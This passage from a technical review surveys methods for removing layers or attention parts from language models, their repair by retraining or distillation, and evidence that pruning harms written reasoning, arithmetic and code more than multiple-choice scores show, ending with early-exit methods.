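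Their last experiment is more relevant to pruning. In all seven models, pairs of layers with a higher CKA tended to have a smaller joint part, but the strength of the correlation varied from −0.19 to −0.66. Kim and Lim then removed the neighboring layers that each measure rated safest or riskiest, without retraining. For pairs of layers, the perplexities were:

| Model | Intact | Safest by CKA | Riskiest by CKA | Safest by joint part | Riskiest by joint part |
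|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 34.7 | 68.2 | 139.4 | 70.2 | 85.5 |
| Pythia-1B | 30.4 | 76.3 | 233.1 | 233.1 | 90.6 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 26.1 | 50.8 | 216.0 | 50.1 | 169.2 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 22.0 | 36.4 | 141.7 | 38.4 | 39.4 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 19.3 | 32.4 | 178.5 | 35.8 | 178.5 |
| OLMo-1B | 24.4 | 88.9 | 901.9 | 49.3 | 145.8 |
| Amber-7B | 11.0 | 55.7 | 26.9 | 23.8 | 26.7 |

CKA was a good guide to which layers could be removed from the Pythia models, but not from Amber-7B. In Amber, removing layers 27 and 28, which were safer to remove according to CKA, raised perplexity to 55.7, while removing the supposedly riskier layers 1 and 2 raised it only to 26.9. CKA also misranked blocks of three and four layers in Amber. Across all possible blocks in that model, CKA had almost no correlation with the damage from removal.

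The joint part is not a dependable replacement for CKA. In Pythia-1B, the pair of layers that ranked safest by the joint part was the riskiest, as CKA correctly indicated. Across blocks of two, three and four layers in the seven models, the safest block by CKA was the better choice in 14 of 21 comparisons and the safest by the joint part was better in 6. In the remaining comparison, both measures gave the same block. The joint part correlated with damage in the expected direction in every case, though sometimes very weakly. A small joint part shows only that layers hardly depend on one another, and a layer that works independently can still do something essential.

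All seven models are small by current standards and date from 2023 or 2024. The tests used one collection of Wikipedia text and covered only neighboring layers, so they would miss a late layer that depends on a much earlier one. The amount of computation also grows quickly with group size, since a group of k layers needs 2ᵏ partial runs, or 64 for six layers.

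## Removing whole layers and repairing the model

Researchers deleted layers from neural networks well before large language models existed. In 2016, Veit, Wilber and Belongie removed single layers from trained residual image networks, which add each layer's output to its input as transformers do. Most deletions barely changed the error rate. In 2019, Fan, Grave and Joulin introduced LayerDrop, which skips random layers during a transformer's training. The trained model still works when layers are missing, so engineers can make it shallower without retraining it.

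Ordinary language models get no such preparation. Methods for shortening them mostly follow the same steps:

1. Run a small sample of text, the calibration text, through the intact model and record the vectors between layers.
2. Score every layer, or every block of n neighboring layers.
3. Delete the layers with the lowest scores and connect the layers on either side of each gap.
4. Train the shortened model briefly to repair the damage. Some methods skip this step.

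### ShortGPT

Men and colleagues remove layers without repairing the model afterwards. Their method, ShortGPT, uses passages from books to calculate each layer's Block Influence, then deletes the layers that score lowest. They removed about a quarter of the parameters from four models and tested the pruned models on 13 benchmarks, including MMLU (four-option exam questions on many subjects) and XSum (one-sentence summaries of news articles).

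| Model | Parameters removed | Average of 13 tests | MMLU | XSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 27.1% | 47.8 → 41.2 | 45.4 → 44.0 | 19.4 → 0.7 |
| Llama-2-13B | 24.6% | 55.1 → 50.5 | 55.0 → 54.7 | 23.5 → 17.6 |
| Baichuan2-7B | 24.2% | 57.7 → 49.1 | 53.9 → 45.8 | 20.8 → 0.0 |
| Baichuan2-13B | 24.7% | 62.3 → 54.4 | 59.5 → 52.1 | 25.0 → 15.1 |

(For Llama-2-13B, the paper's introduction gives an MMLU score of 52.2 after pruning instead of 54.7.)

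Men and colleagues summarize this as keeping about 90% of performance. That is somewhat generous, because on two of the 13 tests all four intact models scored no better than guessing, so their scores had no room to fall. Without those two tests, Llama-2-7B keeps 84% of its average score instead of 86%. The average also hides that both 7-billion-parameter models almost completely lost the ability to summarize an article, while Llama-2-7B's exam score hardly changed.

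### A contiguous block and light retraining

Gromov and colleagues delete the single block of neighboring layers with the smallest angular distance between its input and output. They then repair the model with QLoRA, a training method that saves memory by storing the original weights in 4 bits, leaving them unchanged and training only small matrices added to them. The repair used 164 or 328 million tokens of C4, a collection of web text, and each experiment fitted on one GPU.

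MMLU scores stayed nearly flat as more layers were removed, then dropped abruptly to 25%, the score expected from random guessing. The drop came at 45 to 55% of layers removed in the Llama-2 models, 35% in Mistral-7B, 25% in Phi-2 and only 20% in the Qwen models. Llama-2-70B scores about 69% with all its layers and stayed close to that until roughly 40% of them were removed. On MMLU, retraining preserved the scores only a little better and delayed the drop only slightly.

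In the retrained models, by contrast, the loss on C4 rose slowly and steadily with every layer removed, with no jump at the point where MMLU accuracy collapsed. Llama-2-70B could still predict web text fairly well with 80% of its layers missing, although its MMLU accuracy was at chance level.

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions can stay the same while the loss gets worse, because the right option can remain the most probable even as its probability falls. For example, when ShortGPT removed 5 of the 32 layers in a quantized Llama-2-7B, perplexity rose from 8.0 to 11.4 but the MMLU score stayed at 43.17.

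It is less clear why the loss doesn't jump when the accuracy collapses, and Gromov and colleagues leave the question open. Part of the reason is probably that they repaired the models on C4 and then measured the loss on other C4 texts. Predicting the next word of a web page also depends a lot on grammar and common phrases, which a shortened model can relearn more easily than the facts needed for an exam.

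### A small network in place of the block

Retraining spreads the work of the missing layers over the layers that remain. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Streamlining Redundant Layers to Compress Large Language Models*, argue that it is easier to put something small in the gap. Their method, LLM-Streamline, deletes the block whose input and output have the highest cosine similarity and trains a small network f to minimize

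average of ‖f(vector entering the block) − vector leaving the block‖²

on 30,000 texts. The network is either one feed-forward part or one transformer layer that starts with the weights of the first deleted layer. Only f needs training, so the rest of the model doesn't have to be in memory at that stage.

With about a quarter of the parameters removed, the results were:

| Model | Tests | Intact | Block deleted | Feed-forward part added | Transformer layer added |
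|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 12 multiple-choice tests | 49.2 | 44.0 | 45.8 | 45.2 |
| Llama-2-7B | 3 tests with written answers | 32.0 | 19.5 | 22.4 | 24.7 |
| Llama-2-13B | 12 multiple-choice tests | 57.0 | 54.5 | 53.2 | 53.1 |
| Llama-2-13B | 3 tests with written answers | 36.9 | 22.0 | 28.4 | 27.9 |

The replacement clearly helped with written answers but, surprisingly, made the larger model slightly worse on multiple-choice questions. Chen and colleagues suspect that accuracy is misleading here, because a damaged model can guess correctly. On a set of school reading questions, pruning turned 305 right answers into wrong ones and 353 wrong answers into right ones, so accuracy went up. The researchers therefore also report stability, the share of questions on which the original and pruned models are both right or both wrong, with more weight on questions where the original was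 confident. For Llama-2-13B, stability was 81.1 when the block was deleted and 84.9 when a feed-forward part replaced it.

They also compared the replacement with LoRA, which trains small added matrices throughout the model. After one extra round of training on next-word prediction, the best replacement for Llama-2-7B reached an average accuracy of 46.8, against 44.5 for LoRA. The replacement used about half as much GPU memory as LoRA and a tenth as many texts.

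No version of LLM-Streamline restored the model's performance on GSM8K, one of the three tests with written answers. Llama-2-7B's score fell from 16.5 to about 2. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) also reports arithmetic failures that persist after retraining.

Summarization scores can also differ widely between unrepaired models of nearly the same size. Llama-2-7B scored 14.8 on XSum with its block deleted and not replaced, while ShortGPT's version of the same model, which differs in size by only about one layer, scored 0.7.

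### Does it matter which layers go?

Gromov and colleagues tried a rule that needs no measurement. It keeps the last layer and deletes the ones just before it, from the top down. This quickly ruined Llama-2-70B without retraining, but after retraining it came close to the similarity method on MMLU, yes/no reading questions and C4. The similarity method kept scores slightly better before they dropped, though the simple rule may have delayed the drop a little.

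The near-tie may be partly due to overlap between the two rules. The blocks with the smallest angular distance are usually deep, so when an engineer removes 30 or 40 of 80 layers, many of the removed layers must be the same under either rule.

Men and colleagues also tested removing the deepest layers first, without retraining. This did well on MMLU but raised perplexity more than Block Influence did. Both teams therefore agree that deepest-first removal without retraining harms next-word prediction, but they disagree about how much it harms exam scores.

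To find out how far similarity is from the best possible choice, Su, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Repair Changes Which Layers to Remove*, simply tried the alternatives. They grouped layers in twos and tested every set of up to six groups (four in the largest model), about 53,000 pruned models in all. They tested each set with and without a repair called ReplaceMe, which needs no gradient training. It uses the last layer before a gap. Let m be the output of that layer's feed-forward part and y everything else in the residual stream at that point. ReplaceMe finds the matrix T that makes

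y + m·T

as close as possible, in squared distance, to the vector that used to leave the deleted block. It then multiplies T into the layer's existing weights, so the repaired model is no larger than the unrepaired one.

The perplexities at the largest number of removed layers were:

| Model | Layers removed | Intact | Best set without repair | That set, then repaired | Block chosen by cosine similarity, repaired | Best set with repair |
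|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 12 of 28 | 26.5 | 229.2 | 80.2 | 99.5 | 76.0 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 12 of 34 | 32.0 | 93.5 | 64.1 | 149.8 | 51.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12 of 32 | 13.7 | 84.2 | 44.1 | 94.0 | 35.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 8 of 40 | 15.0 | 23.1 | 25.6 | 21.3 | 19.1 |

Cosine similarity was never close to the best way to choose layers at these sizes. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the block it selected and then repairing the model still gave a higher perplexity than removing the best set of layers without repair.

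The best layers to remove also depend on whether a repair follows. Without one, removing two nearby layers harms the model more than the two separate removals combined, and this extra harm fades as the distance between them grows to several layers. That fits Kim and Lim's finding that neighboring layers compute some things only together. When eight or more layers were removed without repair, the best sets were always spread over two or three places, and removing the best single block instead gave a perplexity 18 to 588% higher. With the repair, one matrix can replace much of what a whole block computed jointly, so the best set became one block, sometimes with a second, separate run of layers.

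A model with low perplexity can still score poorly on exams. When Su and colleagues chose which layers to remove from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-14B by the effect on Wikipedia text, they removed middle layers, and MMLU scores fell to between 24 and 28%, about the level of guessing. Removing the deep layers that ShortGPT selects left scores of 67 and 68% with a quarter of the layers gone. When Su and colleagues chose layers by the effect on MMLU questions instead, they also removed deep layers.

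Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *Rethinking Layer Redundancy*. They compared seven ways of choosing which layers to remove from three eight-billion-parameter models, without repairing the models afterwards. The simplest, one-shot, removes each layer alone, measures the damage, and then deletes the layers whose removal did the least. With seven layers gone from Llama 3.1, average perplexity was 21.0 with one-shot and 19.6 with the best of the more elaborate searches. Changing what the search was meant to preserve made far more difference. When they chose seven layers to remove from Qwen3-8B by their effect on common-sense questions instead of web text, one-shot raised average perplexity from 15.6 to 7,165. The model could hardly predict text, yet it still answered 55% of multiple-choice test questions correctly, against 74% before.

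Their claim that search adds little is too strong for Qwen, where other search methods beat one-shot by five to seven percentage points on those tests. Su and colleagues also found that search helps more if it repairs each candidate before testing it. When they applied the repair only after their own search had finished, perplexity was 19% higher on average.

A similarity score favors removing deep layers but keeping the last one, which is usually right for exam questions, but the simple deepest-first rule does the same without computing a score. The score can still prevent a bad cut in a model that isn't retrained. Retraining shrinks its advantage, and Su and colleagues found that their better selections also lost part of their lead. After 200 steps of LoRA training, only 1 to 2% remained in Qwen3-1.7B, but 16 to 30% remained in Llama-3.1-8B. They did not test the deepest-first rule, so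 nobody knows how it compares with the best possible sets of layers to remove.

### Spreading the cuts over similar groups

*Locality-Aware Redundancy Pruning for LLM Depth Compression* (Yun, Kim and colleagues, 2026) introduces LoRP, a method that compares all layers with one another. Yun, Kim and colleagues found that similarity falls quickly with distance between layers in Llama-3.1-8B, where two layers have an average cosine of about 0.45, and more slowly in Qwen3-14B, where the average is about 0.64. LoRP sorts the layers into two to four clusters of similar layers, with more clusters for models like Qwen. It deletes one layer from each cluster, then makes any remaining deletions in whichever cluster has the most similar layers left. It never deletes the first or last layer.

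Without any retraining, the results for three of their settings were:

| Model | Layers removed | Accuracy, intact | ShortGPT | LaCo | LoRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7 of 32 | 67.8 | 57.1 | 57.0 | 57.2 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 9 of 32 | 66.2 | 52.3 | 54.0 | 58.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 11 of 40 | 71.2 | 50.5 | 47.6 | 52.8 |

LaCo merges neighboring layers instead of deleting them. LoRP was the most accurate method in eight of ten settings, and LaCo was the most accurate in the other two. LoRP's advantage was much larger in perplexity than in accuracy. In Qwen3-14B, average perplexity rose from 12 to 37 with LoRP and to 277 with ShortGPT.

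These are real improvements over ShortGPT, but all the models are badly damaged. The comparison also leaves out the deepest-first rule and doesn't include retraining, after which simple choices do best. In Llama-3.1-8B, LoRP removed layer 10 and layers 22 to 27, so its choice differs from an ordinary deep block by a single layer.

That one layer may matter a great deal, because models pruned without repair can fail erratically. Removing seven layers from Llama-3.1-8B by LLM-Streamline's rule, without its replacement network, raised average perplexity above 2,000, but removing nine raised it only to 183.

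### Removing only the attention parts

Deleting only the attention or feed-forward part of a layer can work better than deleting the whole layer. He, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *What Matters in Transformers?*, used cosine similarity to compare the residual stream before and after each attention part and each feed-forward part. They then deleted the parts that changed the stream least, without retraining, and evaluated the pruned models by their average score on eight tests, mostly multiple choice.

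| Removed | Llama-2-13B | Speed | Mistral-7B | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 68.2 | 1.00× | 70.3 | 1.00× |
| 8 whole layers | 60.7 | 1.24× | 58.6 | 1.32× |
| 8 feed-forward parts | 61.9 | 1.08× | 53.4 | 1.06× |
| 8 attention parts | 68.1 | 1.13× | 69.8 | 1.23× |
| 12 attention parts | – | – | 67.3 | 1.40× |
| 16 attention parts | 66.1 | 1.29× | – | – |

Some of the difference comes from size. In Llama-2-13B, a feed-forward part has about twice as many weights as an attention part, so removing 8 feed-forward parts should be compared with removing 16 attention parts. The model still scores higher with the attention parts removed, at 66.1 compared with 61.9.

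In Mistral-7B, where groups of heads share keys and values, a feed-forward part has about four times as many weights as an attention part. Removing 4 feed-forward parts left a score of 66.9, almost the same as removing 12 attention parts, and saved more memory for weights, but it made the model only 3% faster. Removing attention from such a model mainly makes it faster and shrinks the KV cache, since a deleted attention part needs no keys or values.

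*Attention Is All You Need but You Don't Need All of It* supports the result for Llama-2-13B, where removing a third of the attention layers lowered the average score on another set of tests by 0.9%.

*Uncovering the Redundancy in Transformers via a Unified Study of Layer Dropping* (He, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a later version of their work, gives three reasons why attention parts change the stream so little. Many heads attend to only a few tokens, the vectors of different tokens have become very alike, and the outputs of attention are small compared with the stream. Removing feed-forward parts, by contrast, makes it hard for the model to tell tokens apart. This is plausible, because attention mixes the vectors of different tokens, while the feed-forward part works on each separately and can make them more distinct.

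The same redundancy appeared in models with random weights, so training cannot be the only cause.

Newer small models tolerate less removal. Llama-3-8B's average score dropped from 67.6 to 65.8 with 12 of its 32 attention parts removed, and to 55.4 with 16 removed. With 16 removed, its MMLU score fell from 65.5 to 38.2. Llama-3-70B lost nothing on average with 32 of its 80 attention parts removed, and 1.8 points with 40 removed. Removing an attention part also removes any retrieval heads in it, but none of these tests requires finding a detail in a long document.

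### How Nvidia made the Minitron models

Nvidia's Minitron models combine these ideas with much more retraining. *Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation* (2024) describes the first of them. The developers chose which layers to remove by Block Influence or by how much perplexity rose when a layer was removed. They could also reduce the model's width by cutting attention heads, feed-forward neurons and dimensions of the residual stream. They ranked these units by the strength of their activations on calibration text, averaging over the tokens in each text and then combining the averages across texts by taking the square root of the sum of their squares.

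The follow-up, *LLM Pruning and Distillation in Practice* (2024), keeps the ranking for width but changes how layers are chosen. Following Gromov and colleagues, it deletes one contiguous block, but it picks the block whose removal does the least harm on Winogrande, a test in which the model decides which of two nouns fits a gap in a sentence. There are only a few dozen candidate blocks, so each can be tested directly without a similarity score.

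They retrained the pruned models by distillation only, minimizing the KL divergence from the original model's next-token probabilities. The first paper recommends also matching the original model's internal vectors when many layers are removed. Retraining used 94 billion tokens for a four-billion-parameter model made from Llama 3.1, and 380 billion for an eight-billion-parameter model. Even 94 billion is about 300 times the most tokens that Gromov and colleagues used.

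For models of up to 15 billion parameters, Nvidia's developers recommend reducing width rather than depth because it preserves more quality. Men and colleagues had instead concluded that models have more redundancy in depth than in width, after ShortGPT beat two methods that reduce width, but they compared the methods without retraining. Width pruning probably gains more from long retraining, because narrowing a model changes the input and output of every layer, whereas deleting layers leaves the remaining ones intact. Removing layers still gives a larger speedup, because a GPU has to run layers one after another but can process the parts of a wide layer at the same time.

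## What layer removal destroys that common tests miss

Most of the evidence that layers are dispensable comes from multiple-choice tests, in which the model usually generates no text. The test software appends each option to the question, calculates the probability the model assigns to it, and takes the most probable option as the model's answer. An answer therefore counts as correct even if the model gives the right option a probability of only 0.28 and each of the three wrong options 0.24.

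To write an answer, a model has to pick each token from its whole vocabulary, which has 151,936 entries in Qwen3. Each token then becomes part of the input for the next, so if the model wrongly writes that 32 × 6 is 364, the next line starts from 364.

### How small errors add up

Suppose an intact model gets each step of a solution wrong with a probability of 0.1%, and a pruned model with a probability of 1%. If a single wrong step spoils the answer, the chance of a correct solution is (1 − error rate)ⁿ for n steps:

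| Steps | Intact model | Pruned model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 99.0% |
| 10 | 99.0% | 90.4% |
| 100 | 90.5% | 36.6% |
| 1,000 | 36.8% | 0.004% |

A test with one step per question would show a difference of less than one percentage point.

The formula assumes that errors are independent and equally likely at every step. In real models, one mistake can make the next more likely, but a model that checks its work can also catch a mistake and recover. Errors also cluster in certain kinds of steps, such as multiplication. The table illustrates how fast damage can grow, but it would be a poor forecast for any particular model.

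### The same questions in two formats

Song, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, removed one layer at a time from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B and scored the models on MMLU in two ways. When they compared the probabilities of the given options, only the first few layers mattered much. When the models wrote their answers to the same questions, removing middle and deeper layers also caused substantial drops. Part of the difference may be due to formatting, since a written answer must also be in a form that the scoring software recognizes.

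In *The Benchmark Illusion*, Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared Qwen3-8B's answers to individual questions in nine languages before and after pruning. They used Wanda to set half the weights to zero, which damages the model differently from removing layers. Of the questions that the intact model had answered correctly both as multiple choice and in writing, there were 12% in English and 39% in Swahili for which the pruned model still picked the right option but could no longer write the answer.

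In these cases, the first token of the right answer had typically dropped from first place to third or fourth. Across all questions in a smaller test, the model's top answer was right 37.8% of the time, down from 46.9%, but ten random samples contained the right answer almost as often as before (56.3% against 57.0%). Pruning had therefore mostly lowered the ranking of right answers without eliminating them. Smaller Qwen models more often also lost the ability to pick the right option.

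The scoring may slightly exaggerate the damage. When asked when the Azores were discovered, the intact model answered "Around 1427" and the pruned model answered "the 15th century". The pruned model's answer was marked wrong although it is true.

### How much one GPU can restore

In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, Shrestha and colleagues removed about a quarter of the layers from four models and tested how much of the models' performance on written answers they could restore by training on a single GPU. They took about 90,000 prompts from an open dataset, replaced the dataset's answers with new ones written by the intact model, and used QLoRA to train the pruned model to imitate them. Llama trained this way retained 63% of its original performance on written answers, compared with 32% when trained on the dataset's own answers.

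The table gives each pruned model's score after this training as a percentage of the intact model's. Block Influence determined which layers to remove. HumanEval+ and MBPP+ are programming tests.

| Model | 7 multiple-choice tests | 4 tests with written answers | GSM8K | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ | XSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90.3 | 63.4 | 75.8 | 63.4 | 39.0 | 75.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 80.5 | 46.8 | 32.9 | 28.3 | 39.8 | 86.1 |
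| Mistral-7B | 82.1 | 42.1 | 39.5 | 50.9 | 71.5 | 6.6 |
| Gemma2-2B | 85.9 | 45.5 | 25.9 | 38.9 | 29.8 | 87.6 |

Percentages like these overstate how much multiple-choice performance a model keeps, because a model that guessed at random on Llama's seven tests would still get about 52% of the original score. Counting only accuracy above guessing, Llama kept about 84%, still well above 63%.

The earlier finding that retraining nearly erases the difference between similarity scores and the deepest-first rule doesn't hold for written answers either. In Llama, the deepest-first rule kept 89.5% of multiple-choice performance, almost the same as Block Influence, but only 36.6% of written-answer performance. Most of that difference came from summarization, where the model kept 3% of its score. In Mistral, deepest-first did slightly better than Block Influence.

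General training data might be poorly suited to restoring mathematical ability, so Shrestha and colleagues also trained all the weights of three pruned models on GSM8K's training problems. The intact models generated eight solutions to each problem, giving about 54,000 training examples. This training raised pruned Llama's accuracy on the GSM8K test from 0.9% to 51.5%, compared with 79.3% for the intact model. Pruned Qwen rose from 2.1% to 65.2% (89.4% intact), and pruned Mistral reached only 11.3% (46.1% intact).

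However, training can restore more than these scores show. The same team's Llama reached 60.1% after the lighter training on general prompts, and Mistral reached 28.5% with reinforcement learning on GSM8K, though its score fell sharply when that training went on too long. Oddly, heavier training on exactly the right kind of problem did worse, probably because the settings of that run were far from ideal.

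### Arithmetic and brackets

Earlier studies mostly blamed repetition for pruned models' failures, since these models often get stuck writing the same phrase. To check this, Shrestha and colleagues removed single layers from Llama, Qwen and Mistral and measured repetition alongside test scores. The two often did not match. In Qwen and Llama, the text remained largely fluent near the layers whose removal ruined mathematics and programming. Removing layer 24 of Mistral sharply increased repetition without a corresponding drop in scores, because the model gave a valid answer before it started rambling.

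The fluent solutions contained simple mistakes. In one problem, a pruned model correctly worked out that there were 32 chickens, each laying 6 eggs a day. It then wrote that 32 × 6 = 364 and 364 × 7 = 2448, both of which are wrong.

To separate arithmetic from writing, the team asked the models 200 questions such as "What is (7 + 5) - 6?" and checked only the first token of the answer, which was always a single digit. Errors can't build up over one token, but removing a layer near the middle of Llama still lowered accuracy substantially. Removing a quarter of the layers reduced average accuracy across three models to 29%. Retraining recovered part of the loss, bringing Llama to about 50%, compared with 60% when intact.

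Layer removal caused similar damage in programming. Removing layer 23 of Qwen sharply increased mismatched brackets, such as a square bracket closed by a round one, and a single mismatch stops a program from running. Models missing a quarter of their layers still made such errors after retraining. Compounding errors and repetition both do damage, but the models also lose some of the skills needed for a single step.

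### Which layers mathematics depends on

*Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training* (Nepal, Shrestha and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study from the same group, disabled each layer of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B in turn. Disabling one of the most critical layers (23 in Qwen, 15 and 18 in Llama) reduced accuracy on GSM8K and MATH500 by 60 to 80%. On TriviaQA, which asks for short facts, the largest drops were only 10 to 30%. The same layers were critical in the base models and in versions with instruction tuning, distillation or reinforcement learning, which suggests that pretraining largely determines which layers matter.

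This could help explain why the deepest-first rule harms Qwen's mathematics so much. Removing the top quarter of Qwen's 28 layers takes out layer 23, and the model then kept 15% of its GSM8K score, compared with 33% when Block Influence chose the layers. In Llama, the rule removes only layers well above layer 18, and the model kept 63% of its score. Neither study tests this explanation directly.

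Nepal and colleagues also found that the way tokens cluster changes most around the critical layers. They suggest that these layers relate different kinds of tokens, such as numbers and operators, but call the analysis exploratory because it used one long prompt per task.

The critical layers are in different places in other models. In Qwen3-8B, Song and colleagues found that removing layer 6, 23 or 35 sharply lowered accuracy on GSM8K, by more than 50 percentage points in the worst cases. Layer 35 is the last layer, and removing certain individual heads in it lowered accuracy about as much as removing the whole layer.

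Block Influence can miss important layers because its scores depend on the calibration text. Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains*, calculated it for Qwen3-8B on different texts. The three layers ranked least important were 20, 17 and 21 on books, and 2, 3 and 1 on mathematics problems. For Llama-3.1-8B, the ranking hardly changed.

### Longer thinking stops helping

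Reasoning models usually do better when they can generate more tokens before answering, a gain called test-time scaling. Wang and colleagues measured how this gain changes when one to three layers are removed from Qwen3-8B or from s1.1-7B, a version of Qwen2.5-7B trained on 1,000 long solutions. They chose the layers with ShortGPT, the deepest-first rule and LaCo, and let the models generate between 512 and 8,192 reasoning tokens.

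Qwen3-8B kept most of its accuracy with one layer removed, and it still improved with longer thinking. With two or three layers removed, accuracy fell sharply and longer thinking helped little. In s1.1-7B, removing one layer substantially reduced the gain from longer thinking. Removing two eliminated the gain, and longer thinking sometimes lowered accuracy. Qwen3-8B's MMLU score declined only gradually as ShortGPT removed more layers.

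On AIME24, a set of 30 competition problems, Qwen3-8B with one layer removed solved 35% with the shortest thinking and 45% with the longest, averaged over the three methods. With two layers removed, it solved 8% and 15%. Thinking longer still helped it solve the equivalent of two more problems, but neither that nor sampling up to 32 solutions per problem made up for the loss of the second layer.

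The pruned models often repeated themselves. Wang and colleagues count a text as looping if some sequence of 30 tokens occurs in it at least ten times. The intact s1.1-7B looped in 30% of its texts, and in 77 to 97% after one layer was removed. In Qwen3-8B, the share of looping texts rose from 10% to 100% when ShortGPT removed two layers. Penalizing repeated tokens made the results worse. With one layer missing, the strongest penalty reduced Qwen's AIME24 accuracy from 48% to 12%, perhaps because a mathematical argument has to repeat its own numbers and symbols.

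Looping doesn't explain all of the lost accuracy. Qwen3-8B with two layers removed by LaCo looped no more often than the intact model, but even after LoRA training it solved at most 5 of the 30 AIME24 problems. Training all the weights on worked solutions nearly eliminated loops but didn't restore accuracy. For example, one problem involved finding the smallest prime with a certain property, which is 17. Before this training, the pruned s1.1-7B found 17 and then repeated the same line about it endlessly. Afterward, it no longer repeated itself but settled on 11 and gave a wrong final answer.

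Wang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning on 1,000 or 10,000 examples cannot restore test-time scaling, but their own search over LoRA settings makes this less certain. With two layers removed by the deepest-first rule, Qwen3-8B solved 93.4% of MATH500 and 56.7% of AIME24 (17 of 30 competition problems) at the best of five learning rates. They chose the learning rate using the test problems, which inflates such results. The same table lists identical MATH500 scores for two different models, so it may contain a mistake. Even with these caveats, the AIME24 score is high enough to call their conclusion into question.

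Reasoning models with many weights set to zero seem to fail somewhat differently. *To Reason but Not to Stop* (2026) reports that their main problem is that many solutions never end, and that those that do end are mostly right. That may be because the models finish the easier problems. On AIME-25, raising the token limit from 16,384 to 65,536 cut the share of unfinished solutions from 42.5% to 12.5% in a 7-billion-parameter model with half its weights removed. Accuracy barely changed, so most of the newly finished solutions must have been wrong.

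Pruned models can also lose their speed advantage by writing longer answers. *Improving the Chain-of-Thought Compressibility of Pruned Reasoning Models via Long--Short Contrastive Pruning* (2026) describes a pruned model that lost only 1.9 points on GSM8K but used 799 reasoning tokens on average instead of 386. It lost 14 points on the harder AIME problems. Removing a quarter of the layers makes Llama or Qwen about 1.3 times as fast per token, which doesn't save time if the answers become twice as long.

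### Larger training budgets

Nvidia spent far more on recovery than any of these researchers could, so Shrestha and colleagues tested its released Minitron model, which has half the layers of Llama 3.1 8B and was distilled on 94 billion tokens. After further training on self-generated answers, it scored 23.9% on GSM8K and 15.3% on MBPP+, which they report as 49% and 34% of the original performance. The 49% implies a baseline of about 48.6%, which is base Llama's score. The instruction-tuned version scored 79.3%, and the pruned model kept only 30% of that. On single-digit arithmetic, it did much worse than the original, which scored 58%.

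They treat this as suggestive evidence only, because Minitron differs from their own models in the share of layers removed, the choice of layers, the training data and the training procedure. They also acknowledge that Nvidia got much better results after several further stages of training. *LLM Pruning and Distillation in Practice* gives these results, along with those of a second model that has the same number of parameters but is narrower instead of shallower:

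| Test | Llama 3.1 8B | Narrower model | Model with half the layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, after distillation | 48.6 | 41.2 | 16.8 |
| GSM8K, after instruction training | 83.8 | 79.8 | 71.1 |
| HumanEval, after instruction training | 72.6 | 47.0 | 42.7 |

The instruction training began with math and programming examples and ended with two rounds of preference optimization, which trains a model toward better-rated answers. This training closed most of the gap on GSM8K, but both small models remained far behind on HumanEval. The HumanEval loss therefore probably comes mostly from having about half the parameters, and only a little from the missing layers.

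The strongest evidence for recovery comes from a reasoning model. *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2* (2025) reports that Nvidia reduced a model from 12 to 9 billion parameters by removing layers and narrowing the rest. Nvidia then distilled it on more than 130 billion tokens, including some very long texts, and added preference optimization and reinforcement learning. It calls the result comparable to the original on most benchmarks. *Nemotron-H* (2025) reports nearly unchanged accuracy for a 56-billion-parameter model cut to 47 billion, which lost five of its ten attention layers. Both models are hybrids that use Mamba, an alternative to attention, in many layers, so the results may not carry over to ordinary transformers. Nvidia also measured these results itself, and both models lost a smaller share of their parameters than Minitron did.

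The method is evidently good enough for released models, since Mistral built the small models in *Ministral 3* (2026) by repeatedly pruning and distilling a larger one during pretraining.

### What "little loss" meant

In the earlier studies, "little loss" mostly meant that a pruned model still ranked the right answer first on short multiple-choice questions. Some researchers also tested the model's writing, as Men and colleagues did with summaries, but averaging the scores over many tests could hide the damage.

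A pruned model may still work well for sorting messages into categories, but far fewer layers are redundant when a model has to write mathematics, code or summaries. When Shrestha and colleagues removed just two layers and retrained, Qwen kept 80 to 90% of its performance on written answers, depending on which layers they removed. Llama kept about 85% with two of their selection methods but 57% with the deepest-first rule. Removing the layers made the models about 1.1 times as fast.

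## Stopping early: predicting a token before the last layer

Deleting a layer takes it away from every token, including the one digit in a calculation that depended on it. Early exit keeps all the layers and decides for each token how many to run. In a 32-layer model with exits after layers 8, 16 and 24, the procedure is:

1. Run the layers up to the next exit.
2. Apply an exit rule, which estimates whether the prediction at this depth is good enough.
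3. If it is, output the token and skip the remaining layers. If not, return to step 1.
4. If a token fails all three tests, run it through all 32 layers.

A rule that lets the model stop earlier saves more computation but also lets through more wrong tokens. *A Survey on Dynamic Neural Networks for Natural Language Processing* (2022) sorts stopping rules into those that measure confidence at a single layer, those that combine the predictions of several layers, and those that a model learns.

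### Waiting until the layers agree

Early methods for BERT put a small classifier after every layer and stopped as soon as one was confident. But a classifier after an early layer can be confident and wrong. In *BERT Loses Patience*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2020) stop only when the predicted class has stayed the same t times in a row, and they call t the patience.

A test of the rule used ALBERT, a compact relative of BERT that uses the same weights in all 12 layers. With a patience of 6, the model can stop after layer 7 at the earliest, which limits the speed-up to 12/7, or about 1.7. The measured speed-up was 1.57, and the average score on eight language tasks rose from 84.4 to 85.1. On separate test data, it rose from 80.4 to 80.9.

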